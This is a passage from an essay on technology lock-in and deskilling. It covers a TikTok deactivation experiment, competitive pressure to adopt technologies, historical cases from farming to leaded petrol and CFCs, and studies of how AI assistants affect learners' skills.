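The fall from $55 to $39 is the familiar network effect, in which TikTok is less valuable to a user when fewer other students are on it. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the average TikTok user would pay for everyone to quit, despite requiring payment to quit alone.

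These figures also give a rough estimate of the non-user cost. If the average user is at $0 when nobody on campus has TikTok, they are at −$24 when everyone has it. Quitting alone would make them another $55 worse off, at −$79. The non-user cost, measured against nobody on campus having TikTok, is therefore $79 for four weeks. For Instagram it is $53. Users stay because quitting alone would leave them even worse off, but an observer who saw only their choice would conclude that TikTok was doing them good.

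People without accounts wanted the platforms gone even more. Of them, 83 percent would pay to remove TikTok from campus and 56 percent to remove Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 40 percent gave for TikTok and 76 percent for Instagram.

The researchers ran the same experiment with map and navigation apps to check whether students just disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of other people putting down their phones. Students valued these apps highly even when asked about everyone giving them up, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. General hostility to apps is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result also shows that a technology can change its users without trapping them in this way. A driver who follows GPS directions may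 lose some knowledge of the streets, but does little harm to a neighbour who uses a paper map.

### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. Instagram's average of $6 therefore reflects a minority who felt more strongly than the rest.

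Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform, and the pattern reversed. Among Instagram users, 57 percent said yes, compared with 33 percent of TikTok users. The researchers found that individual students' answers were closely related to the amounts they would pay, but the group figures don't match well. This may be because some TikTok users wanted only a month's break, not a world without the platform. The experiment is good evidence that many users are in a trap, but it doesn't show how many.

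Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, which would make their answers closer to guesses. Bursztyn and colleagues report that students put its chances at about 45 percent on average for Instagram, and that those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence. Even if the deactivation had gone ahead, not every student on campus would have quit. The researchers therefore think they have underestimated the harm.

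That may be right for a campus, but it is less clear what would happen if a platform disappeared altogether. Students who gave up TikTok for four weeks could still use Instagram, and vice versa, so they may have been paying partly to move to another platform. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students don't represent all users, and that older adults and children may have quite different preferences. Students who live and socialize together are probably more afraid of missing out than most people.

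Bursztyn and colleagues found hints of the same thing in a survey on luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. In it, 44 percent of people who had bought such goods for themselves said they would prefer a world without any of those brands, as did 69 percent of people who owned none. The questions were hypothetical, with no money at stake, so the answers are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

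A firm can profit by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's Messages app, which uses green bubbles to mark an iPhone user's exchanges with people who have other companies' phones. Some American teenagers dread being the one who turns a conversation green. The colour makes an iPhone no better at sending messages, but it gives people another reason to own one. (The researchers also draw policy proposals from their results, which belong with the other ways of governing a technology that people already depend on.)

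The first section's test for lock-in was whether informed people would keep a technology if they could leave without loss. The TikTok experiment shows that the answer depends on whether people decide alone or together. A student would still keep TikTok if everyone else stayed, even if nothing else made quitting hard. Quitting would involve no loss only if the other users left too.

### Firms and states under competition

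Firms and states can face the same pressure in a harsher form, because a firm that refuses a useful technology may lose its customers and a state may lose its territory. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this argument in 2015 and again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Responding to some historians' argument that technology merely opens a door and leaves people free to decide whether to walk through, he said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

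Dafoe's argument starts with a new technology that most groups could ignore. One group adopts it and gains an advantage. Its rivals must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. The technology spreads in both cases, even if it makes no one's life better. He mentions the agricultural revolution, which probably left the typical person less healthy and worse off for a long time. Farming may have spread anyway because it feeds more people from the same land, so farmers came to outnumber their neighbours.

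In a simple example, two firms each earn 10. A new tool would gradually weaken their employees' skills, which would cost any firm that adopts it 2. But a firm that adopts it alone also takes 5 from the other.

| | Other firm refuses | Other firm adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Your firm refuses** | 10 | 5 |
| **Your firm adopts** | 13 | 8 |

Adopting is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt and end up with 8 instead of 10, even though neither has misunderstood the tool. Each would prefer that both gave it up, but a firm that did so alone would fall from 8 to 5.

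The evidence for Dafoe's argument is mostly long historical patterns. Transport has become faster, buildings taller and materials more durable, and these trends don't seem to depend much on any one person's decisions. Competition could explain them, but they could also have happened because people everywhere like fast transport and durable materials. The agricultural revolution is better evidence, because farming seems to have spread despite making many people worse off.

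Dafoe thinks that many claims about path dependence are probably overstated, and competition is one reason why. A firm that keeps an inferior technology can lose to its rivals, and the technology then disappears along with the firm. Britain's small coal wagons may have lasted so long partly because the railways all worked under the same rules, so none could easily get ahead by replacing them. But competition favours whatever helps a group compete, which may not be good for its members. For example, it will favour a tool that brings victory in five years even if the tool dulls people's judgement over thirty.

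The pressure disappears when competition is weak. In the example, a firm that adopted the tool alone and took only 1 from its rival instead of 5 would end up with 9, so it would do better to refuse. Ottoman rulers could oppose printing the Koran for centuries, perhaps partly because a neighbour who printed it gained no obvious military advantage. Geoengineering, one of the refusals that AI Impacts studied, is a clearer case. If one country cooled the planet, the others would be cooler too, so they would not necessarily fall behind by refusing.

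Rivals can also agree to refuse a technology, but a promise isn't enough, since each firm still gains 3 by breaking it. Suppose the two firms set a penalty of 4 for adopting the tool. If an inspector always catches offenders, a cheating firm loses more than it gains, so the agreement holds. If the inspector catches only half of them, the expected penalty falls to 2, and both firms will cheat. An agreement to refuse large, visible equipment is therefore easier to enforce than one to refuse a program that employees can run on their own computers. The agreement also has to include every serious competitor, because a third firm that never signed could adopt the tool and take business from both.

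## Historical cases: technologies that stayed and technologies that were withdrawn

Agreements to give up a useful technology sometimes hold, even among many competitors. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and almost the whole world has since stopped making them. But the number of cars grows every year, even though governments have known for about a century that cars kill large numbers of people.

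Six cases may help to explain why some technologies stay and others are withdrawn. The useful questions about each are what it was good for, when people knew about the harm, what kept it in place, how its users had changed, and what ended its use, if anything did. Farming, synthetic pesticides and cars have stayed, while leaded petrol and CFCs have gone. The sixth case, firearms in Japan, is disputed. Historians of Japan mostly reject the common claim that the country gave them up in the seventeenth century.

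### Farming

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, starting about 11,000 years ago. Its main benefit, feeding more people from the same land, also made it hard to give up. Suppose a valley can feed 100 people who forage or 1,000 who farm. If a band of 100 takes up farming and grows by only half a percent a year, it will reach 1,000 in about 460 years. If it then went back to foraging, nine people in ten would have to starve or move away.

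Foraging knowledge also disappears. Foragers have to know which plants are safe, how to treat the ones that aren't, and where the animals will be in each season. Their children learn this by going along with them. After ten generations of farming, few people would be left to teach it, and much of the land where it applied would have become fields.

Early farmers probably had worse health than foragers. The evidence comes mainly from skeletons, because children who are often ill or underfed tend to become shorter adults. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that work in the 1980s linked the arrival of farming to shorter people and more bone disease, and that later studies have largely confirmed this. It attributes the loss of height to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and the diseases of settled life. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic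 review that found declining height in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth was stunted after farming arrived, then gradually recovered over some 6,000 years.

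Height did not decline everywhere. In some regions it stayed the same or rose, and in others it rose slightly before a long fall. Some of these exceptions involve wet rice, which gives higher yields than most early crops.

Researchers disagree more about what the skeletons mean. Early farmers in the central Mediterranean were small, but their numbers were growing. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that their bodies may have diverted energy from growth to reproduction, so their small size was not purely a sign of hardship. Farmers' bones were also weaker, but *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* points out that weaker bones don't necessarily break more often.

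James Wood and colleagues raised a more general problem in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). Many diseases take a long time to mark a bone, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness for years, while a frail person who died within a week may leave a healthy-looking one. More marks in a farmers' cemetery could even mean that more people were surviving illness. The problem is probably less severe for height, and the loss of height is well established in many regions. It is less certain that the typical early farmer was worse off, although a poorer diet and more infection make it likely.

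This dispute matters little for lock-in, because farming populations grew on either view. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes that settled life shortens the gap between births. Farmers could hardly have noticed any harm, since height fell over many generations and nobody kept records.

A few groups did give up farming. The Cheyenne, who had grown maize in villages in what are now Minnesota and the Dakotas, became mounted bison hunters on the Great Plains during the eighteenth century. But they numbered only a few thousand, and they had horses and an enormous supply of bison.

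### Synthetic pesticides

A field of a single crop provides abundant food for any insect that eats it, so farming has always had a pest problem. Cheap synthetic insecticides, beginning with DDT in the 1940s, seemed to solve it. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, report that farmers in Ghana welcomed pesticides partly because they could see the insects dying. The benefits of older methods, such as leaving land fallow for some years, were harder to see.

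The harms appeared quickly. Houseflies resistant to DDT turned up within a few years, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought the wider damage to public attention in 1962. Even so, farmers used 3.73 million tonnes of pesticides in 2023, twice as much as in 1990, according to FAO's *Pesticides use and trade. 1990–2023* (2025), a data release from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. (This includes weedkillers and fungicides, so it isn't a measure of dependence on insecticides.)

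The main alternative to chemical pest control is integrated pest management. Farmers who practise it rotate their crops, encourage the natural enemies of pests, and spray only when the pests would do more damage than the treatment costs. Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, used the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical control remained dominant even though many people claimed it was inferior.

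Part of the explanation is biological. Each spraying kills most of the pests but spares the few that can tolerate the chemical, and their offspring inherit the tolerance. The spray also kills wasps, beetles and other insects that had kept pests down, so species that used to do little damage become serious pests. The farmer responds by spraying more. A farmer who stops at this point does not get the original field back, because the pests are now resistant and their enemies are gone.

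Bakker, Van der Werf and colleagues (2020), in *Neonicotinoids in global agriculture*, describe this "pesticide treadmill" in five places. Cotton growers in Sudan sprayed once a season in 1960–61 and eight times a season in 1980–81. Growers in Nicaragua sprayed five times a year in the mid-1950s and 28 times a year by the late 1960s, while average yields fell by 15 to 30 percent.

Neighbours are another part of the explanation. Their spray drifts, as the previous section described, and useful insects fly into their sprayed fields and die. Wolff and Recke therefore think that adjoining farms are much more likely to switch successfully than the same number of scattered ones. Switching can also disrupt trade. If tomato growers in Ghana began to rotate crops, they would have to find buyers for at least three other crops, but the traders they know specialise in tomatoes.

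Lenders and suppliers made spraying harder to stop. Nicaraguan cotton growers depended on bank loans, and the loan contracts specified which chemicals to use and how often. In Sudan, agrochemical companies offered to take over pest control entirely and guarantee the farmer a minimum yield.

Pesticides also changed what farmers knew. Farmers in Ghana became skilled at choosing and applying them, while their knowledge of other methods declined. According to Wolff and Recke, by the time these farmers noticed the harm, they could no longer go back to traditional methods. Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agriculture, links reliance on pesticides to farmers knowing less about how crops and insects interact and being less able to interpret what is happening in a field. Seeds that arrive coated with insecticide take this further, because the farmer has no reason to check for pests.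 In 2011, 57 percent of the American land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton had seeds coated with neonicotinoids, a newer class of insecticide. Bakker and colleagues note that farmers who want untreated seed can have trouble finding it.

Some farmers have partly escaped their dependence on pesticides. Sudan cut cotton spraying from eight times a season to three without losing yield. It trained farmers and insured early adopters against losses, so they didn't have to risk a harvest on an unfamiliar method. Nicaragua's programme reduced pesticide use by 30 percent in the 1970s and raised yields, but it had too few trained technicians, and farmers went back to spraying when a drought brought new pest outbreaks.

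These results are evidence that chemical control was locked in, at least for those growers, because they did better with less of it. Wolff and Recke, by contrast, assume that integrated pest management is superior. But Bakker and colleagues looked for places where farmers were documented to have escaped the lock-in, so their cases can't show how often farmers escape. Banning a single chemical often achieved little. When Sudan banned mixtures containing DDT, for example, growers at first switched to other insecticides.

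### Cars

Cars gave people speed, privacy and the freedom to live far from a railway station. Their main harm was obvious early on. By 1925 motor vehicles were killing more than 20,000 Americans a year, many of them pedestrians.

At first many people blamed the driver when a car hit a pedestrian. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how city dwellers of the time saw streets as places for people to walk and children to play. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists' clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it. Motoring groups also promoted the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed where they liked. By the 1930s most Americans accepted that streets were for cars and that pedestrians should keep out of the way. This change in norms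 affected everyone, including people who never learned to drive.

The physical city changed more slowly but more permanently. The philosopher Ivan Illich called the result a radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). In a radical monopoly, cars of any make displace the ways of getting around that people could manage for themselves, whereas in an ordinary monopoly one company sells all the cars. Shops move to the edge of town because customers can drive there, and customers then need a car to reach them. Even people who are able and willing to walk no longer have anywhere useful to walk to.

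Illich also argued that cars saved much less time than people thought. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he estimated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That comes to less than five miles an hour, a little faster than walking. The figure is a useful provocation, but it depends heavily on wages and on what one counts. It also gives every mile equal weight, although people can drive to a hospital or a better job that is too far away to walk to.

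A person without a car in a city built for cars is at a disadvantage, much like a student without TikTok whose classmates use it. But the students could escape more easily by all quitting together. Their social life could start to recover the week they deleted the app, while people in Houston would still live miles from the supermarket if they all gave up driving.

Some places have partly reversed their dependence on cars. Traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1971, more than 400 of them children, and parents formed a protest movement called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder"). Over the following decades Dutch towns built cycle paths and slowed traffic. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, though most households still own a car. The change was easier for them because their towns were still compact and many people had never stopped cycling.

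### Leaded petrol

Removing lead from gasoline took most of a century, even though it was much easier than removing cars from cities. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Manufacturers could then build more powerful and efficient engines. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923.

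Warnings about leaded gasoline came almost immediately. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. The makers suspended sales, but in 1926 an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research, and the lead industry funded most of that research for the next forty years.

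Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, argued that lead was a normal part of the human body because he found it even in people who lived far from traffic. The geochemist Clair Patterson replied in 1965 that these levels were typical but not natural, and that Americans probably carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Lead pollution had spread so widely that no unexposed people were left for comparison. Patterson and his colleagues later used old Greenland ice and the bones of ancient Peruvians instead.

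The United States began withdrawing leaded petrol partly to protect catalytic converters. From 1975 most new cars had these converters to reduce smog, and because lead ruins them, the cars needed unleaded petrol. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The government then ordered a cut of about 90 percent in the lead content of leaded petrol by 1986, and banned the fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Japan had already phased it out in the 1980s. The European Union banned it in 2000, and sub-Saharan Africa stopped using it by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, almost 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

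Midgley knew in the early 1920s that adding alcohol to petrol instead of lead would prevent knocking, but it took far more alcohol than lead, and nobody could patent its use. Refiners later found other ways to make good petrol without lead. Most drivers only had to use a different pump to switch to unleaded petrol, though some older engines needed lead to protect their valves.

Leaded petrol changed people by damaging their brains. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. But this damage did not make anyone want leaded petrol or need it to drive. A change in users matters for lock-in only if it makes the technology harder to leave or its harm harder to recognize, and any such effect here was probably small.

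Only a few companies made the lead additive, and they used their profits to defend it. Innospec, the last major producer, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

### CFCs

In 1928, Midgley also helped invent CFCs as refrigerants. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, so they made refrigerators much safer, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

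For 46 years nobody knew of any serious harm from CFCs. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were stable. The molecules drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

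CFCs were phased out first where they were easiest to replace. In 1978 the United States banned them in most spray cans, which could use butane or a simple pump instead. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder because the obvious alternatives were the gases that CFCs had replaced. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Governments later strengthened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. They gave poorer countries until 2010, along with money to help them switch.

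CFCs were easier to withdraw because a few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply. Du Pont alone made about a quarter. It had resisted regulation for years and had slowed its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. But in 1986 it began to support international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Its reasons are still disputed. The scientific evidence against CFCs had become stronger, but Du Pont also stood to sell substitutes at higher prices, and a limit on all producers would stop rivals from undercutting those substitutes with cheaper CFCs.

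The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, so a country gained little advantage over its competitors by refusing to join. Scientists could check for cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

Users barely noticed the change, because a new refrigerator looked the same and kept food just as cold. But many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

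### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Unleaded petrol and new refrigerants did the same job as the products they replaced. A country that gave up guns and went back to swords would be a much stronger example of refusal. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told such a story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, summarises it.

Portuguese sailors brought two guns to Japan in 1543. The country was in a civil war, and its craftsmen quickly learned to make excellent copies. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle. In Perrin's account, Japan began to give up guns in 1603, mainly because the samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, hated being at the mercy of peasants with a little training. The government took control of gunmaking and allowed very few new guns. Guns fell out of use and stayed out of use until 1853, when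 American warships arrived and Japan's rulers realized they could not defend the country with medieval weapons.

Perrin concluded that people can control technology. Watt doubted that such an unusual case proved this, since Japan was then a feudal country at peace and closed to most foreigners. By Dafoe's reasoning in the previous section, a state without armed rivals can safely do without the best weapons.

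Japanese historians have a more basic objection, which is that Japan never gave up guns. The article *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence from local records. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned only 200. A group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, officials in one domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and a new lord returned them the next year.

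Villagers used these guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The unusual thing was how seldom people shot each other. Enomoto attributes this partly to severe punishment and partly to an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not fire on each other. Villages also decided who could have a gun. One refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish, and gave the gun to someone more trustworthy. (Japan's strict modern gun laws, she argues, date from the Allied occupation after 1945 and not from this period.)

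Perrin was right that guns lost much of their military role. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how they took on other roles, from farm tools to symbols of rank, depending on who owned them. Gunmaking also declined, and newer European designs never spread. But this happened mostly because the wars had stopped, and a great many working guns remained in the villages. Japan is therefore a better example of restraining one use of a technology than of withdrawing it. Villages could restrain the use of guns against neighbours and still allow it against boar because these are separate acts.

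### What made withdrawal possible?

| Technology | When people knew of the harm | Was there a substitute? | Had users changed in ways that made leaving harder? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Thousands of years later | Not for so many people | Yes, in numbers and skills | Stayed |
| Synthetic pesticides | Within a few years | Yes, but it took training and cooperation | Yes, in skills | Stayed, with some local reductions |
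| Cars | Within a few decades | Only where places were close together | Yes, in where they lived and in norms | Stayed, with some local reductions |
| Leaded petrol | Almost immediately | Yes | Hardly | Gone from road fuel by 2021 |
| CFCs | After 46 years | Yes, for most uses | Hardly | Almost gone |
| Firearms in Japan | Immediately | Peace reduced the need | Not much | Stayed, but mostly for farming and hunting |

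The two clear withdrawals fit the rule that a society can give up a technology when a substitute preserves the benefit and users have changed little. The rule also fits some of what happened in the other cases. Many countries banned DDT, but their farmers went on spraying other chemicals. Motorists gave up leaded fuel and went on driving. Both ingredients could be replaced without ending the habits built around them.

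Having a substitute does not guarantee that a harmful technology will be withdrawn. Alcohol could have replaced lead as a petrol additive in the 1920s, but leaded petrol lasted another hundred years. Knowing about the harm early did not help much either. People knew lead was dangerous from the start but took decades to act, whereas the Montreal Protocol came only 13 years after the first warning about CFCs.

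One reason for this difference is that Du Pont could expect to sell the replacement for CFCs, whereas the makers of lead additives had much less to gain from unleaded petrol and fought it for as long as they could. The number of producers doesn't explain the difference, because both industries had only a few. A small group of companies is easier to regulate, but it is also better at lobbying, as Olson would have predicted.

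A technology can sometimes be withdrawn even after it has changed its users. Sudan's cotton growers cut their pesticide spraying by more than half, although they had to learn a different way of farming to do so. Training and insurance made this possible, which suggests that it is often worth paying people to give up a technology. But the growers still used some pesticides, and Nicaragua's relapse shows how easily such reductions can be reversed.

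Six famous cases whose outcomes are already well known can't establish the rule. The two successes both involved chemicals that came from a few factories and did measurable harm, and either fact might explain the outcome as well as the rule does. The two parts of the rule are also hard to separate, because if a substitute works exactly like the original, users have nothing to relearn, however much the original changed them.

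The biggest gap in the six cases is that none is a complete withdrawal of a technology that had given its users new habits or wants that tied them to it. Neither leaded petrol nor CFCs had done so. Cigarettes come closer, and their decline suggests that the rule is too pessimistic. Nicotine changes what smokers want, and for most of the twentieth century nothing else satisfied that want as well. Yet the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022. The decline was slow, and much of it came from young people who never started.

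## What reliance on a tool does to skill

The Ghanaian farmers who took up pesticides lost much of their knowledge of older methods because they stopped using those methods. People build a skill by attempting a task and correcting their mistakes, and they keep it by continuing to do the task. A tool that does the task for them takes away this practice, even if nobody intended it to.

An experienced person who relies on a tool can lose the skill it replaces, which researchers call deskilling. A translator who spends ten years checking machine translations may find it hard to translate from scratch. A beginner who has always had the tool may never acquire the skill. People may also give up sooner, like a student who still knows how to do long division but no longer bothers to finish it. All three effects lower a person's score on a test without the tool, so they are easy to confuse, but they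 need different remedies. A lost skill may come back after a few refresher sessions, but someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning. Someone who gives up may only need a good reason to continue.

Some tools give their users more practice. A chess computer is always available as an opponent, and the player still has to find the moves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A tool's effect on skill therefore depends partly on which part of the work it takes over.

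### Automation before generative AI

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring such a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But after a long time spent watching the computer, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Because operators have to take over when the process is going wrong, they also need more skill than usual.

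Bainbridge thought the same was true of understanding. Operators learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens, and they remember little of what they hear in a classroom. She warned that the automated systems of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice.

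Automation can be worthwhile even when it erodes skill. Suppose operators working by hand handle 80 percent of situations well, and a computer handles 95 percent. After years of automation, the operators would handle only 70 percent well by hand, but they have to take over only 1 percent of the time. The plant now handles almost 95 percent of situations well, up from 80 percent. But if that 1 percent includes emergencies that could destroy the plant, the owners may regret the lost skill.

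Bainbridge offered an argument with few measurements, and later research on pilots supports only part of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that cockpit automation had left pilots' manual control largely intact but had done more damage to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. One possible reason is that airline pilots still fly most take-offs and landings by hand, while the computer spares them much of the thinking in between.

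The evidence on satellite navigation is weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot found in 2020 that people who used GPS more had worse spatial memory, and that their memory declined faster over three years. But only 13 of the 50 drivers returned for the later test, and the larger studies described in the first section found no significant effect on wayfinding.

Calculators are the best-studied counterexample. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. However, the earlier review found a negative effect on children of nine or ten, who were still learning basic arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might affect skill differently because it can do the reasoning and writing as well as the arithmetic, but they consider the question open.

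### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three alone.

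People who had lost the assistant solved 57 percent of those three problems, compared with 74 percent in the control group. But the comparison was flawed because of how the researchers checked that everyone could do basic fractions. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

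Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and excluding anyone who got all three wrong. The two groups then lost similar shares of their members, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That is about one fewer correct answer for every six people. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions and found a larger gap.

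| Test without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped questions account for about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers for the rest. So people who had used AI both gave up more often and made more mistakes when they did try. (In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.)

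The control group probably got fewer answers wrong because they had just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. A quarter of an hour is too short for the other participants to have forgotten how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people skipped problems because they had got used to instant answers, which made working a problem out feel slow. Participants also received the same payment however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. A student might try harder in an exam that mattered.

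The gap was concentrated among people who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They made up 61 percent of the AI group in the second experiment and solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group, and the few who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89 percent. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions from the start. The groups did about equally well on the opening problems, but those were only three easy questions, too few and too simple to rule out earlier differences between the groups.

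### Learning something new

The people in the fraction experiments had learned fractions at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill their participants did not yet have. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

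The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the control group, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants in the AI group used much of the time they might have saved to write questions to the assistant, and one spent as long as 11 minutes doing so.

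The groups differed most on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found that the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Fixing those errors gave them practice in debugging, a skill programmers will need to check code that AI writes.

Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people let the assistant write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Another four kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors. They were the slowest group and had the lowest quiz score, 24 percent. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about the same as the control group. Only two people had the assistant write the code and then asked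 it questions until they understood the result. They had the highest average score, 86 percent.

These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own way of working. But the pattern matches the one in the fraction experiments, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI wrote the code. Two people who pasted in the same generated code could learn very different amounts.

The researchers had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In their first trial run, 35 percent of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next one despite stricter instructions. For the main study, they switched recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues had only asked people not to use outside help, so some of their control group may have cheated, which would make the gap look larger than it was. But people who had just lost their assistant had at least as much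 reason to cheat.

### Answers or hints

In 2025, Bastani and colleagues tested whether hints protect learning. They assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, a version that gave hints, or only their books and notes. According to Yao's summary, ordinary ChatGPT raised students' grades on the practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. The version that gave hints also raised practice grades, and its users did not do worse on the exam.

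This is better evidence than the comparisons within the AI groups in the other two experiments, because students did not choose which version they used. It also shows that assisted work can be misleading, since a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that ordinary ChatGPT was helping. The hint tutor prevented a loss in exam grades but did not clearly improve them.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone that did produce a gain. Google and Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 students, either to ordinary lessons or to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others on an independent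 company's tests, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The margin of error was wide, from almost no effect to nearly twice the measured gain.

Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1 percent of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4 percent. Students rarely pressed it for answers, perhaps because a classmate sat beside them and a teacher was in the room. The trial can't show that the questions caused the gain, because no class used a version that gave answers, and none followed the same lesson plan without AI. Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' role as essential. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its analysis plan in advance.

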